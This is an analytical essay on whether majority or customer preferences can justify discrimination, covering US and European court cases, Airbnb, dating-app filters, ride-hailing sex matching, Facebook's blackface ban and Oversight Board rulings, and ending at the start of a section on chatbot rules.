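Insurers charged men more for car cover because men's crashes cost more. Other businesses have treated people differently because their customers wanted them to. Courts in the United States and Europe generally reject customer preference as a defence, since accepting it would allow discrimination wherever it was popular enough to affect sales. They make exceptions for a few jobs, mainly those where a worker's sex is part of the service or where a customer has to undress.

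Employers in the leading cases could rarely show that most of their customers shared the preference they cited. Pan Am had evidence that most passengers preferred stewardesses, but other employers relied on a few complaints or a manager's impression. Online platforms add a difficulty because their users often turn people down themselves, using tools the company provides.

### Pan Am's passengers

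Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan Am in 1967. The airline rejected him because it hired only women for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes an exception where religion, sex or national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it. The exception does not cover race or colour.

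The airlines' trade association had paid an independent polling company to ask passengers whom they preferred to be served by. *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1970), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, gives the results. Two rows add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Passengers and situation | Stewardess | Steward | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
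| All passengers, overall | 79% | 3% | 18% |
| Women, overall | 69% | 5% | 26% |
| Men, overall | 85% | 2% | 14% |
| All passengers, rough flight | 61% | 15% | 24% |
| All passengers, emergency | 25% | 54% | 24% |

Most male and most female passengers said they preferred to be served by women, but the court does not report that they were asked whether an airline should refuse to hire men. Pan Am turned their taste in service into a hiring rule, much as a dating site might turn its members' likes into a ranking.

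Pan Am also argued that its passengers had good reasons for preferring women. A psychiatrist testified that people shut in an aircraft cabin are anxious, and that women are better at calming both sexes. An industrial psychologist added that few men had the right combination of traits and that interviewers could not reliably pick out those who did. The airline interviewed 25,000 to 30,000 applicants a year for about 1,000 jobs, so it used sex as a quick test of personality. The trial judge accepted all this and ruled for Pan Am.

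In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the Fifth Circuit did not dispute those findings but reversed the decision. It held that an employer may restrict a job to one sex only if hiring the other would undermine "the essence of the business operation", and that an airline's essential function is to carry passengers safely. Pan Am still had 283 male stewards on some foreign flights, and nobody had suggested that they made flying less safe. The airline could assess how reassuring each applicant was, but it could not exclude all men just because most might do worse.

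The court thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' prejudices decide whether discrimination was lawful, when Congress had passed the Act largely to overcome such prejudices. The court would consider customers' preferences only where ignoring them left the company unable to provide its main service.

If employers could define the essence of their business for themselves, any of them could escape the law by making charm part of the job. This is a reason for judges to decide what is essential to an airline, even though Pan Am had redefined the attendant's job when it introduced jets in 1958 and said that friendly service and reassurance had become the attendant's main function. The survey also supports Pan Am's case less than it seems to, because a majority of passengers wanted a steward in an emergency, the situation closest to what the court considered essential. If customers'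 preferences had decided who did the safety work, Pan Am might have had to turn away women.

Diaz himself never worked for Pan Am, but the ruling obliged American airlines to open the job to men.

### Southwest and the preference it had advertised

Ten years later Southwest Airlines was still hiring only women as flight attendants and ticket agents. It had built its brand on "love", with attendants in hot pants, and said that its mostly male passengers chose it for that reason. Gregory Wilson sued on behalf of more than 100 men it had turned down.

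*Wilson v. Southwest Airlines Co* (1981), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, explains that Southwest's evidence was much weaker than Pan Am's. In a 1979 survey of what mattered most to passengers, "courteous and attentive hostesses" came fifth, behind punctuality, frequent flights, helpful ground staff and convenient departure times. In another part of the survey, pleasant staff received 6.49% of the responses and attractive hostesses 5.60%. The pollsters added these together and called the staff the largest part of the airline's image. The judge pointed out that some passengers might have ticked both answers, and that neither answer compares women with men.

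Southwest commissioned another survey shortly before the trial. Fifty-nine of the sixty interviewers were women, and 80% of the people they questioned were men. The interviewers introduced themselves as working for Southwest and told respondents that its attractive attendants were one reason people chose the airline. They then asked whether respondents would still fly with Southwest if it replaced some of the women with men. The judge gave the results no weight, and found no persuasive proof that passengers preferred women or would leave if the airline hired men.

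The court asked first whether the job requires workers of one sex only, and then whether that requirement is reasonably necessary to the essence of the business. Southwest failed the first step because men could issue tickets, demonstrate safety equipment and serve drinks. "Love" described how the women did the job, which was otherwise the same as at any airline.

Southwest replied that its essential function was to make a profit. The judge answered that every company has this goal, so accepting the argument would leave the law with no effect. Allowing discrimination only where it prevents losses would also be odd, because a struggling airline could then refuse to hire men while its successful competitor could not. Southwest had also spent ten years encouraging the customer preference that it now said it had to follow.

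The judge contrasted Southwest with Wynn Oil, an oil company that had reserved an international marketing job for men. A trial court had accepted that the company's Latin American customers would refuse to deal with a woman. Under that reasoning, an employer would have been allowed to discriminate if its customers were prejudiced enough. An appeal court rejected Wynn Oil's customer-preference defence the same year.

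### When sex is part of the service

The exception for authenticity covers jobs such as acting. A theatre may look for a woman to play a female role because the audience has come to see that character. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has long accepted this, and the *Wilson* judge thought the same reasoning applied to topless dancers. The worker's sex is inseparable from what the customer pays for in these jobs, but this was not true at Southwest, whose passengers were paying to get from Dallas to Houston.

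The test works well for actors and airline staff but less well for businesses in between. The senators who managed the Civil Rights Act gave the example of a French restaurant that prefers a French cook. A cook from Ohio may make the same food, so diners who insist on a French one are partly paying for their idea of who should cook it. For mixed jobs, the *Wilson* judge asked which part of the job predominates. A restaurant therefore could not claim authenticity merely because its owner found that attractive waitresses increased sales.

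The other main exception protects privacy. Courts have let hospitals and nursing homes match patients with carers of the same sex for help with washing, dressing and using the toilet. An employer can rely on this exception even if most patients don't share the preference. If one resident objects to being bathed by a man, the home can send a woman to that resident without excluding men from its other work.

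### Why the privacy exception does not extend to race

Plainfield Healthcare Center, a nursing home in Indiana, tried to extend that reasoning to race. The daily assignment sheet given to Brenda Chaney, a Black nursing assistant, stated that one resident "Prefers No Black CNAs" (certified nursing assistants). Chaney once found this woman on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a White colleague to help her.

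The Seventh Circuit's *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010) mentions at least two other residents who disliked having Black assistants. The nursing home had close to 200 residents, according to Jacobs (2010), so the known objectors were under 2% of them, and nobody had asked the rest. The burden fell on Chaney and on any resident who had to wait for an assistant who was not Black.

Plainfield said that state law gave residents the right to choose who cared for them. The home's side told Medical Xpress (2010) that "this is their home and everyone else is just a visitor there". The judges replied that state law at most let a resident bring in a White aide at her own expense. It did not require the home to assign its own employees by race, and federal law would have overridden it if it had.

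The court did not apply the essence-of-the-business test, because Title VII has no exception for race. It asked whether the workplace was racially hostile. A workplace meets that standard if the employer is responsible for offensive conduct that is based on race and is severe or pervasive. Colleagues had used racial slurs against Chaney, and the assignment sheet reminded her daily that she worked on different terms from White assistants. The court held that the policy broke the law. It also sent back for trial her claim that Plainfield had dismissed her because she was Black.

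To explain why patients may choose a carer's sex but not their race, the judges observed that the law allows same-sex changing rooms but not White-only ones. The comparison is right, but it mostly restates the distinction. A resident who objects to Black assistants may feel just as uncomfortable being helped in the shower as one who objects to men, so the strength of the discomfort can't explain why the law treats the two objections differently.

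A better explanation is based on what the preference implies about the worker. A woman who wants a female carer to wash her usually has no objection to a man bringing her meals, and a man can ask for a male carer on the same terms. The preference is limited to undressing and doesn't rank one sex below the other. The resident in Plainfield wanted no help from Black assistants with anything, including getting up off the floor. White-only facilities also have a history of marking Black people as inferior, which same-sex changing rooms share to a far lesser degree. This explanation also implies that the privacy exception shouldn't protect a patient who refuses a female surgeon because they doubt that women can operate.

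The court suggested that the home could instead have told residents about its equality policy before admitting them, tried to change their behaviour afterwards, or let any employee ask for protection from an abusive resident. Under the last option, a Black assistant might still avoid the same room, but by her own choice. Medical Xpress reported in August 2010 that Indiana was ending the choice of caregivers by race.

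Workers don't always win similar cases, though. Duane Morris' *EEOC Loses Big At The Seventh Circuit In Systemic Race Discrimination Case* describes a later decision in which the same court distinguished Chaney's case and found that the harassment had not been severe or pervasive enough to change the claimants' working conditions.

### Other people's prejudice in a custody case

Title VII binds employers, but in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) the US Supreme Court considered whether a public authority may act on prejudice it does not share. A Florida court had transferred custody of a White girl from her mother, who had married a Black man, to her father. The judge expected other people to stigmatise the child for living in a mixed-race household, though he did not find the mother or her husband unfit.

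The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It accepted that the girl might suffer from other people's prejudice, but held that the law cannot "directly or indirectly" give effect to private biases. No survey established how common those biases were, and the ruling would have been the same if nearly everyone in Florida had held them.

*Palmore* is a harder case than Pan Am's because the discriminatory decision was meant to protect a child rather than an airline's sales. The Florida judge could claim to be sparing the girl real harm. But his remedy penalised the mother for other people's hostility, and it would have shown every mixed-race couple that they could lose their children because their neighbours disapproved of them. The Supreme Court's ruling interprets the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which restricts governments but not private firms, so it would apply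 to an algorithm that a family court used but not directly to a dating app. The mother never regained custody. The father had taken the girl to Texas, and the Florida courts left the dispute to the courts there.

### European law and a manager's word

In April 2005, a Belgian company called Feryn put up a sign beside the motorway between Antwerp and Brussels to recruit people to install garage doors. According to *The FERYN case* (Aendenboom, 2009), a journalist phoned to ask why the company was short of fitters. A manager said that it had applicants but could not hire people of Moroccan origin, because customers didn't want them in their homes.

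The company produced no count of these customers, so it is unknown how many there were. Aendenboom worked for Belgium's equality body, which first tried mediation. The company promised not to reject anyone because of their origin and to tell the public employment service about its vacancies, but by December it had told the service about none. The equality body went to court and lost at first because it could not name anyone the company had turned away.

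The European Court of Justice ruled in July 2008 that an employer discriminates directly by announcing that it will not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, even if no victim comes forward. Such a statement is likely to deter applicants, so if a victim were required, an employer could avoid liability by discriminating so openly that nobody it would reject applied. The statement also creates a presumption that the employer's recruitment is discriminatory, which the employer can rebut by showing that its practice is different. According to Lexgo's *Unfair recruitment policies under court scrutiny*, the Brussels Labour Court agreed with the equality body in August 2009.

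Advocate General Maduro, who advised the European judges, called the customers' alleged wishes irrelevant. If they were real, they would only show that markets do not cure discrimination by themselves. Suppose ten firms install doors, and a fifth of householders refuse Moroccan fitters. A firm that starts hiring fairly may lose that fifth to the other nine, even if its owner has no prejudice. If all ten have to hire fairly, those householders have no competitor to go to, so a general ban costs each firm less than being the only one to hire fairly would.

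In *Bougnaoui and ADDH* (2017), the European Court of Justice considered a dismissal that followed one client's complaint. Asma Bougnaoui, a design engineer at the French IT consultancy Micropole, wore an Islamic headscarf. After she worked at a client's offices, the client complained that the headscarf had upset some of its employees and asked for "no veil next time". Micropole dismissed her, while praising her professional ability.

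European law has an exception like the American one, for a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". In Bougnaoui v Micropole, a French company had dismissed an engineer after a customer objected to her headscarf, which did not affect her work on software. The EU Court of Justice held that the nature or context of the work must objectively dictate such a requirement, and that an employer's willingness to satisfy a customer does not count. France's highest civil court then overturned the decision that had upheld her dismissal.

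But the judges left employers another way to take account of customers. If Micropole had already had a rule against all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief, its treatment of Bougnaoui would have been at most indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify. The European Court of Justice (2021) set out the conditions in two German cases it decided together, one of them about a childcare provider that had banned such signs for staff in contact with parents and children. The employer must show a genuine need for the rule, apply it consistently, and restrict employees no more than strictly necessary. To show the need, it may cite customers' "legitimate wishes", such as parents' wish to have their children supervised by people who do not display their religion. A ban on only large signs may be direct discrimination, since it would affect headscarves but not small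 crosses.

The conditions stop an employer from inventing a rule after a complaint, but they are less effective when customers present prejudice as a neutral request. The German labour court found that the childcare rule affected almost exclusively Muslim women. A parent who dislikes Muslims and a parent who wants a secular upbringing can make the same request, and the employer may not know the motive. *Headscarves and the CJEU* (2022) describes the worry that such policies let employers act on customers' prejudices, and according to its subtitle the CJEU both protected fundamental rights and pandered to prejudice. The childcare provider also didn't have to show that most parents wanted the ban.

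### Airbnb's hosts

In each of the employment cases, a single employer made the decision. On a room-rental platform, thousands of hosts decide separately whom to accept, and the company can say that it has no policy on race. But the company still decides what hosts see before they answer a request and whether they may refuse it.

In 2015, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky used invented guest accounts, identical except for the name, to send booking requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities. Hosts accepted about 50% of the guests with distinctively White names and 42% of those with distinctively Black names. This gap of 8 percentage points means that guests with distinctively Black names were 16% less likely to be accepted.

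The experiment doesn't show that most hosts discriminated against Black guests or endorsed doing so. The gap would arise even if only 8% of hosts accepted White guests and refused Black ones, while the other 92% ignored race. The share who discriminated against Black guests could be higher if some other hosts favoured them, but each host received only one request, so the data can't show how any host would have responded to both a White and a Black guest. Nobody asked the hosts whether Airbnb ought to let them choose guests by race.

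The pattern among hosts supports this reading. Those who had recently hosted a Black guest showed little sign of discriminating. Refusing a guest also cost many hosts money, because they found nobody else for the same dates.

Airbnb began requiring users to accept a non-discrimination commitment in 2016 and encouraged more hosts to use instant booking, which confirms a guest without the host's approval. From 2018 it hid each guest's photograph until the host had accepted the guest. This removed one signal of race, but hosts could still see the guest's name, which was the only signal in the experiment. In 2022, after a lawsuit in Oregon, Airbnb replaced guests' names with initials there until the host confirmed the booking.

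Airbnb later compared guests' booking success rates by race, as perceived by outside raters. In the United States in 2021, guests perceived as White succeeded 94.1% of the time and those perceived as Black 91.4%. This gap of 2.7 percentage points is smaller than the 8 points in the experiment, but comparing the two does not measure the effect of Airbnb's changes. The experiment's invented guests had no reviews and always needed a host's approval, while Airbnb's figures cover real guests, many of whom had good reviews or booked instantly. The gap among real guests might have been close to 2.7 points before Airbnb changed anything, but the 2021 figures show that a gap remained afterward.

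Limiting hosts' choices is closer to the court's ruling against Pan Am than to persuasion. A host who has switched on instant booking can still hold any view about guests, but loses most opportunities to act on it. Hosts who rent out a room in their own home lose more than those who rent out an empty flat, because their own privacy is at stake. That privacy interest could justify letting a woman who shares her home accept only women, but it gives her no better reason to choose guests by race than Plainfield's resident had.

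### Ethnicity filters on dating apps

The law leaves people most free to choose in dating, and a filter applies their choice before any two people meet. Grindr dropped its ethnicity filter, and Scruff, another app for gay men, announced the same change in June 2020. Hinge and OkCupid kept theirs. Hinge argued that removing the filter would hurt users from minorities, who could struggle to find each other among a White majority without it.

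This argument is serious because the same filter has different effects depending on who uses it. In the earlier example of a site with 800 members in group A and 200 in group B, a member of group A who filters out group B still sees 80% of the members. A member of group B who wants to meet others in group B has to look through five profiles, on average, to find one, and the filter removes the other four. A site could drop the filter and still help members of group B find each other by letting everyone search for shared languages, religion or cultural interests, although these are partly proxies for ethnicity and some people would use them to exclude others.

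Neither group of companies put the question to a vote, and counting the users who switch on a filter would measure only a taste. Users can still skip every profile from group B after a company removes the filter, so the change probably affects mainly those who had excluded a group by habit and will consider a profile when they see it.

### Letting women ride with women

The choice of a driver's sex is harder to classify. In September 2023, Lyft introduced an option that gives women and nonbinary riders and drivers priority in matching with each other. Uber announced a similar option in American cities in July 2025, starting with Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit. Uber's lets women request women drivers and lets women drivers request women passengers. Neither company promises a match, since only about a fifth of Uber's American drivers are women.

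In November 2025, men who drive for the two companies sued them in California. The men argued that the options give them fewer rides because of their sex and reinforce the idea that men are dangerous. Most drivers are legally contractors, so the men relied on California's Unruh Act, which bars businesses from discriminating by sex, among other characteristics.

When passengers can ask for a female driver, whether male drivers lose rides depends on how busy the women are. Suppose a city has 80 male and 20 female drivers and 1,000 ride requests a day, so that each driver gets ten. If the women have no time for more than ten rides each and 100 passengers ask for a woman, the women take those 100 instead of 100 others, and the men still get 800 rides. But if each woman has time for 15 rides and 300 passengers ask for a woman, the women take all 300. The men then get 700 rides, or 8.75 each, which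 is an eighth fewer than before. A company could measure the men's loss from its own records and compensate them if it was large.

The existing exceptions for privacy and authenticity do not quite fit, because passengers don't undress in a taxi and the driver's sex doesn't make the ride any less authentic. The companies' best argument is safety, which the *Diaz* court treated as essential to carrying passengers. Men commit most sexual assaults, and a woman alone in a stranger's car at night has few ways to protect herself. But the great majority of male drivers never assault anyone, and a court applying the two-step test would ask whether all or nearly all men are unable to do the job safely. As with the pension contributions in *Manhart*, an accurate statement about a group is a weak reason for penalising its members. A passenger could also cite crime statistics to justify avoiding drivers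 of a particular race, and hardly anyone would want Uber to offer that option.

Sex does differ from race here in relevant ways. The fear is of a specific kind of attack, which men commit mostly against women, and the option also protects women drivers, who may otherwise avoid night work or the job altogether. If it brings more women into a trade that is four-fifths male, it widens women's access to work even as it narrows men's. Like the privacy exception, it leaves men most of the job, whereas Pan Am excluded them entirely.

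These reasons make the option easier to defend than a racial filter, but they don't show that the companies need it. Identity checks, audio recording and a code that confirms the right driver reduce the risk from dangerous men without turning away other men. If those measures made women about as safe as the option does, the case for sorting drivers by sex would rest mainly on comfort, which was not enough for Pan Am. If they left women less safe, the male drivers would be asking women to accept a higher risk of assault so that men could get an equal share of the rides.

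The dispute is over whether male drivers should be put at a disadvantage. Counting the women who use the option can't settle that, because it would show only how many want a woman driver for themselves. A majority of passengers might approve of putting male drivers at a disadvantage, but a poll of passengers would leave out the drivers.

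## Content rules: Facebook's ban on Black Pete images

A platform's content rules can go further than the court ruling that made Pan Am consider men as flight attendants. Passengers could still say they preferred women after that ruling, but a platform can remove what members of the majority post. In August 2020 Facebook banned images of blackface. The ban covers Zwarte Piet (Black Pete), a character in a Dutch children's festival whom white people traditionally play in black face paint. Most Dutch people probably still opposed changing the character at the time, and in November 68% of respondents to a large poll called Facebook's ban a bad thing.

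The Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's content decisions, upheld the removal of a Black Pete video in 2021, although some members thought the evidence of harm was too weak. The company, now called Meta, loosened many of its rules in January 2025, partly because it considered them out of touch with mainstream debate, but it kept the ban on blackface.

### The figure and the rule

Dutch families exchange presents on 5 December in honour of Sinterklaas (Saint Nicholas), who arrives in a parade some weeks earlier with helpers called Petes. The traditional Pete has a black face, an Afro wig and colourful Renaissance-style clothes. Defenders see him as part of a children's tradition with no racist intent, while critics see a caricature of a Black servant. In 2015 a United Nations committee wrote that many people of African descent experience him as "a vestige of slavery".

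In November 2017, well before Facebook's ban, supporters of the traditional figure blocked a motorway to stop demonstrators from reaching the parade in Dokkum. According to DutchNews' *Support for traditional Piet declines, Dutch paper calls for a truce* (2017), three quarters of poll respondents said they could understand why the supporters did it.

NL Times' *Facebook, Instagram ban images of blackface Zwarte Piet, Jewish stereotypes* (2020) reports that Facebook announced its rule on 11 August 2020. The rule added "caricatures of Black people in the form of blackface" to the hate speech Facebook prohibits, whatever the user's intention. The Next Web's examples of banned images include a family photo of a child on Black Pete's lap and a picture of him with the words "Zwarte Piet is not racist". Users may still post such images to condemn blackface or raise awareness of it. They may also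 post images of Petes with only smudges of soot on their faces, as if from climbing down a chimney.

### Was there still a majority?

Two polling organisations tracked Dutch opinion on Black Pete over these years. EenVandaag, a television current-affairs programme, asks its online panel whether his appearance should change. I&O Research offers a list of statements ranging from keeping him black to abolishing him, with gradual change and a mixture of different Petes in between.

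| Year | EenVandaag: his appearance should not change | I&O: he should stay black |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 89% | – |
| 2016 | 74% | 65% |
| 2017 | 68% | – |
| 2018 | – | 50% |
| 2019 | 71% | – |
| 2020 | 55% | 39% |
| 2021 | 56% | 38% |
| 2022 | – | 33% |

The polls have large samples. EenVandaag's *Rapportage peiling Zwarte Piet* (2017) covers 38,255 people, and Lubbe's *Sinterklaas in coronatijd* (2020) covers 28,825 panel members who answered between 7 and 11 November 2020. I&O questioned 3,145 adults in 2018 (NL Times, *Dutch support for blackface Zwarte Piet dwindling*, 2018) and about 2,300 in 2020 (DutchNews, *Support drops for blackface Piet*, 2020).

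None of these polls was taken in August 2020, when Facebook introduced the rule. EenVandaag found majorities against change nine months before the rule and three months after it, so a majority very probably opposed change at the time. On I&O's question, support had already fallen to half by 2018 and was well below half by the end of 2020.

Most of the difference comes from people who would accept a mixture. Lubbe also asked which Petes people would most like to see at a parade, and 37% chose only traditional ones, while another 24% chose traditional and sooty ones together. In I&O's 2020 poll, 39% wanted Black Pete to stay as he was and 21% wanted a mixture that included him. So about 60% in each poll wanted to keep blackface Petes in the festival, but fewer than 40% wanted only those. I&O counts people who want a mixture as supporters of change, but some people with that view presumably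 told EenVandaag that Black Pete's appearance should not change.

These questions are all about the festival, and a person can want to keep a tradition without having a view on what Facebook should allow. Lubbe's respondents also judged the ban itself, and 68% called it a bad thing while 21% called it a good thing. This is the clearest evidence that Facebook was correcting a popular moral preference. Only 55% opposed changing Black Pete, so at least 13% of respondents disliked the ban without opposing a change. But the poll surveyed the Dutch public rather than Facebook's users, and the rule applies to users everywhere.

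The people Black Pete caricatures are a small part of any national sample. *Nederland over (Zwarte) Piet* (Driessen and van der Schelde, 2022) reports I&O's results by descent for November 2022. Among 104 respondents with a Surinamese or Antillean background, 25% wanted Black Pete to stay black, 49% wanted his appearance to change and 17% wanted to abolish Petes altogether. Among respondents with no migration background, 36% wanted him to stay black. The results for the 104 respondents could be off by up to about ten points because the sample is so small, but they suggest that the group most likely to bear the burden was divided too.

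Driessen and van der Schelde also asked whether it would be reason enough to change Black Pete if dark-skinned Dutch people felt discriminated against. Half of the respondents without a migration background said no, and 32% said yes. Many people therefore thought that those feelings should not decide the matter, rather than simply misunderstanding how others felt.

### The Oversight Board's test

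Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its policy recommendations. The Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* sets out case 2021-002-FB-UA in full. The case began with a 17-second video that a Dutch user posted on 5 December 2020, showing a small child meeting Sinterklaas and two Petes in blackface, one of whom put a hat on the child's head. The caption was "happy child!" The video had fewer than 1,000 views and no shares when another Dutch user reported it. Facebook removed it the next day. The user who posted it appealed, saying that the post was meant for the child and that "the color does not matter".

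The Board assessed the removal by the test that international human rights law sets for states that restrict speech. The first requirement is legality, which means a rule must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The Board found the wording of Facebook's rule clear enough, and noted that Facebook had also released an explanatory video in Dutch before the festival.

A restriction must also have a legitimate aim. The Board accepted the aim of protecting Black people's right to equality, but said that sparing people from offence would not be enough.

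Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, which means that no milder measure would work and that the restriction's benefit justifies the harm it does. The members disagreed about this requirement.

The majority argued that many such images together create a degrading environment for Black people, even if each is harmless. If 20,000 families each post a video that 500 of their acquaintances see, the videos get ten million views within a few weeks. The majority cited the Dutch Ombudsman for Children's finding that portrayals of Black Pete can contribute to bullying and exclusion, and reports of Black children who were afraid to go to school during the festival. The majority thought warning screens and labels were too weak, and said that judging each user's intention would be impractical on a platform of Facebook's size. Users could also post adapted versions of the tradition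 instead.

The minority replied that this evidence did not connect posts like the video to the harm. The objection has some merit, because a child whom classmates call Black Pete may suffer just as much even if nobody posts such videos. The majority also cited academic studies that link portrayals of the figure to harm, but its account of them does not separate the effect of Facebook posts from that of parades, shops and television. The minority added that almost any unpleasant image could count as harmful if enough people posted it, so a rule based on cumulative harm is hard to distinguish from a rule against giving offence.

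Neither the majority nor the minority of the Board gave much weight to Dutch popular support for Black Pete. The Board recognised the festival as part of Dutch cultural life, which human rights law protects, but agreed with the UN committee that even a deeply rooted tradition does not justify discrimination. The majority did mention that a growing number of Dutch organisations were promoting other versions. The minority was more concerned with who should settle the question, and feared that Facebook might "distort or even supplant" democratic debate.

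The Board also said that a state could not ban blackface in general and could not restrict this post. It held that a company may set stricter limits if it explains why, so by the Board's reasoning the explanation is part of what justifies the rule. Whether a company should have that authority over its users is a separate question.

### Telling users why

Facebook had told the user only that the post violated its hate-speech standard. Someone who has filmed a happy child may not realize that the problem is face paint, and may think Facebook is accusing them of hatred. The Board asked Facebook to name the blackface rule in such notices, link to an explanation of the harm and publish its reasons for the rule.

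According to Meta's *Case on depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), the company added a sentence to its policy in June 2021 explaining that it prohibits stereotypes historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude particular groups. Meta would tell English-language users whose blackface posts it removed that the content was "dehumanizing", but not which rule they had broken. It said that its reviewers and software often did not record violations in that much detail. It had not yet extended even these notices to other languages, so another Dutch parent would have received no better explanation than the first. In a later case, the Oversight Board repeated its request and asked Meta to notify users in the language in which they use Facebook.

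### Restricting speech and declining to act

Removing a video takes away something the user has already said, even if the user only wanted to show a child to relatives. By contrast, when a dating site refuses to rank group B lower, the 600 members who asked for that rule can still argue for it on the site. Customers of a European insurer that charges both sexes the same price can also still call the price unfair.

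The ban can also affect the argument about the ban itself. If a user posts a picture of Black Pete with a slogan defending him, Facebook removes both. The user can still post the slogan alone, but cannot use the picture to show others that it looks harmless. Equal-service rules do not limit their opponents in this way.

Facebook could answer that it, too, is only declining to act, because it is declining to store and distribute a post. The user can still celebrate with Black Pete, email the video or upload it elsewhere. This answer is fair for a family that wants to reach a few relatives, but weaker for somebody who wants to persuade the public, because other channels may not reach the same audience.

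Other companies had distanced themselves from Black Pete without deleting anyone's posts. According to Lubbe, the web shops Bol.com, Amazon and Coolblue stopped selling most products featuring him, and Google stopped placing advertisements on videos that glorified him or his sooty replacement. Among respondents, 60% thought the shops' decision was a bad thing, compared with 65% for Google's and 68% for Facebook's decision to delete photos. These figures are close, so most objectors seem to have disliked companies taking sides at all.

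Facebook might similarly have left the videos up without recommending them to strangers. For a widely shared post, this would remove much of the exposure that worried the Board's majority. But the video in this case had hardly spread, so this would have made little difference, and Facebook had to choose between leaving it up and taking it down. Deleting a family video burdens the user more than an equal-service rule that refuses to demote group B, so it should require correspondingly stronger evidence of harm.

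### What the ban changed

The ban made it harder to post Black Pete on Facebook and Instagram, but there is little sign that it changed Dutch opinion. In EenVandaag's polls, support for leaving him unchanged fell by 16 points between November 2019 and November 2020. The ban fell in that period, but so did the Black Lives Matter protests and a statement by the prime minister, Mark Rutte, that he had come to understand why people felt discriminated against. Many people who had changed their minds told EenVandaag they wanted to keep the peace or end the yearly argument. In 2021, after a full year of the ban, support was almost the same as in 2020 in both series of polls.

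Other institutions had started replacing Black Pete before Facebook's ban. In 2019 the national parade and the daily television programme about Sinterklaas began using only sooty Petes, which two thirds of EenVandaag's respondents then found unacceptable. A year later, 47% found it acceptable and 43% did not. By 2021, EenVandaag reports, sooty Petes were also the norm in most towns' parades, although 56% of its respondents still wanted no change. Driessen and van der Schelde write that by late 2022 sooty Petes or other kinds of Pete had replaced the fully blacked-up figure almost everywhere.

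Organisers were therefore also correcting a popular preference, and they probably did more than Facebook to change what children saw in the street. Once they switched, there were fewer blackface Petes to film. Counting Facebook's removals would help show how much the ban added, but the company may be unable to count them because it often recorded only that a post was hate speech.

### Meta's appeal to mainstream debate

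On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. He called the restrictions "just out of touch with mainstream discourse" (Tech Policy Press transcript) and cited recent elections as a catalyst, according to Fortune (2025). Meta also said that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

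The change log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* lists many deletions, including specific bans on comparing women to household objects and on saying "I hate" followed by the name of a protected group. Meta also now allows users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs. Blackface remains in the most serious category of violations. But Meta deleted its general statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", which was close to the reason the Board's majority had given for upholding the ban.

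Mainstream debate is a poor measure of majority endorsement. A member of Congress can express a view that few voters share, and people vote for a candidate for many reasons besides their views on content rules. The elections Zuckerberg mentioned also reveal little about what most Meta users think, since 95% of them live outside the United States, according to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The 2020 Dutch poll at least measured opinion on the rule itself. If popular opposition were Meta's standard, the company would have had better evidence for repealing the blackface ban in the Netherlands that year than it offered for most of its changes in 2025.

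A stronger reason for loosening the rules, which doesn't depend on popularity, is that fewer rules should mean fewer wrongful removals. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation that welcomed the changes, notes Meta's admission that 10–20% of its removals may be mistakes. But that doesn't explain why users may call gay people mentally ill but may not say the same of members of a religion. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the new text is aimed particularly at allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people.

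### The Board's response and the rules in 2026

In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. It also wanted Meta to drop the word "transgenderism" from the policy. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) quotes the board's reason: "For rules to be legitimate, Meta must frame them neutrally."

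In other cases, a majority of the Board agreed that Meta should leave up two posts attacking transgender people's access to bathrooms and sports, because they concerned a public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. A majority also let two images of South Africa's apartheid-era flag stay up, even though it found that they broke one of Meta's rules, because removal was not the least intrusive way to address the harm. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the removal of the Dutch family's video, which contained no call for discrimination either. The evidence about Black children in the Netherlands is probably the best explanation for the difference, so the minority's doubts about that evidence matter more.

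Meta has been slow to respond on the wording. The Advocate reports that in March 2026 the company was still "assessing feasibility" and advocacy groups were still waiting for the policy to change.

Meta also does not always enforce the rules it keeps. Its policy bans comparisons between Black people and apes, yet the Oversight Board found that Meta's software and human reviewers had left up two posts that used monkey emojis in this way. Meta removed them in July 2025, only after the Board had taken up the cases. In September 2026 the Board overruled Meta again and ordered it to remove a fake video containing hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). The same month it took up a Ukrainian post about African immigrants filling the country's labour shortage (Oversight Board, *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine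 Case*).

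## Chatbots and image generators: public opinion against the developer's rules

Facebook's blackface rule covers what users post, but the developer of a chatbot or image generator also decides what the system itself produces, based on people's ratings or written rules. The public and developers have clashed less over discrimination than the earlier cases might suggest. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles written by a sample of Americans, and it was less biased than a model trained on the company's own principles. The popular requests that OpenAI rejected or postponed in 2025 were for tailored political messages and erotica.

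The best-known failure was a correction on which nobody had measured public opinion. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and in February 2024 it produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. A US order of July 2025 cites similar pictures as a reason for the federal government to buy only ideologically neutral AI, but the order's supporters and critics disagree about what "neutral" means.

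### From raters' choices to a chatbot's answers

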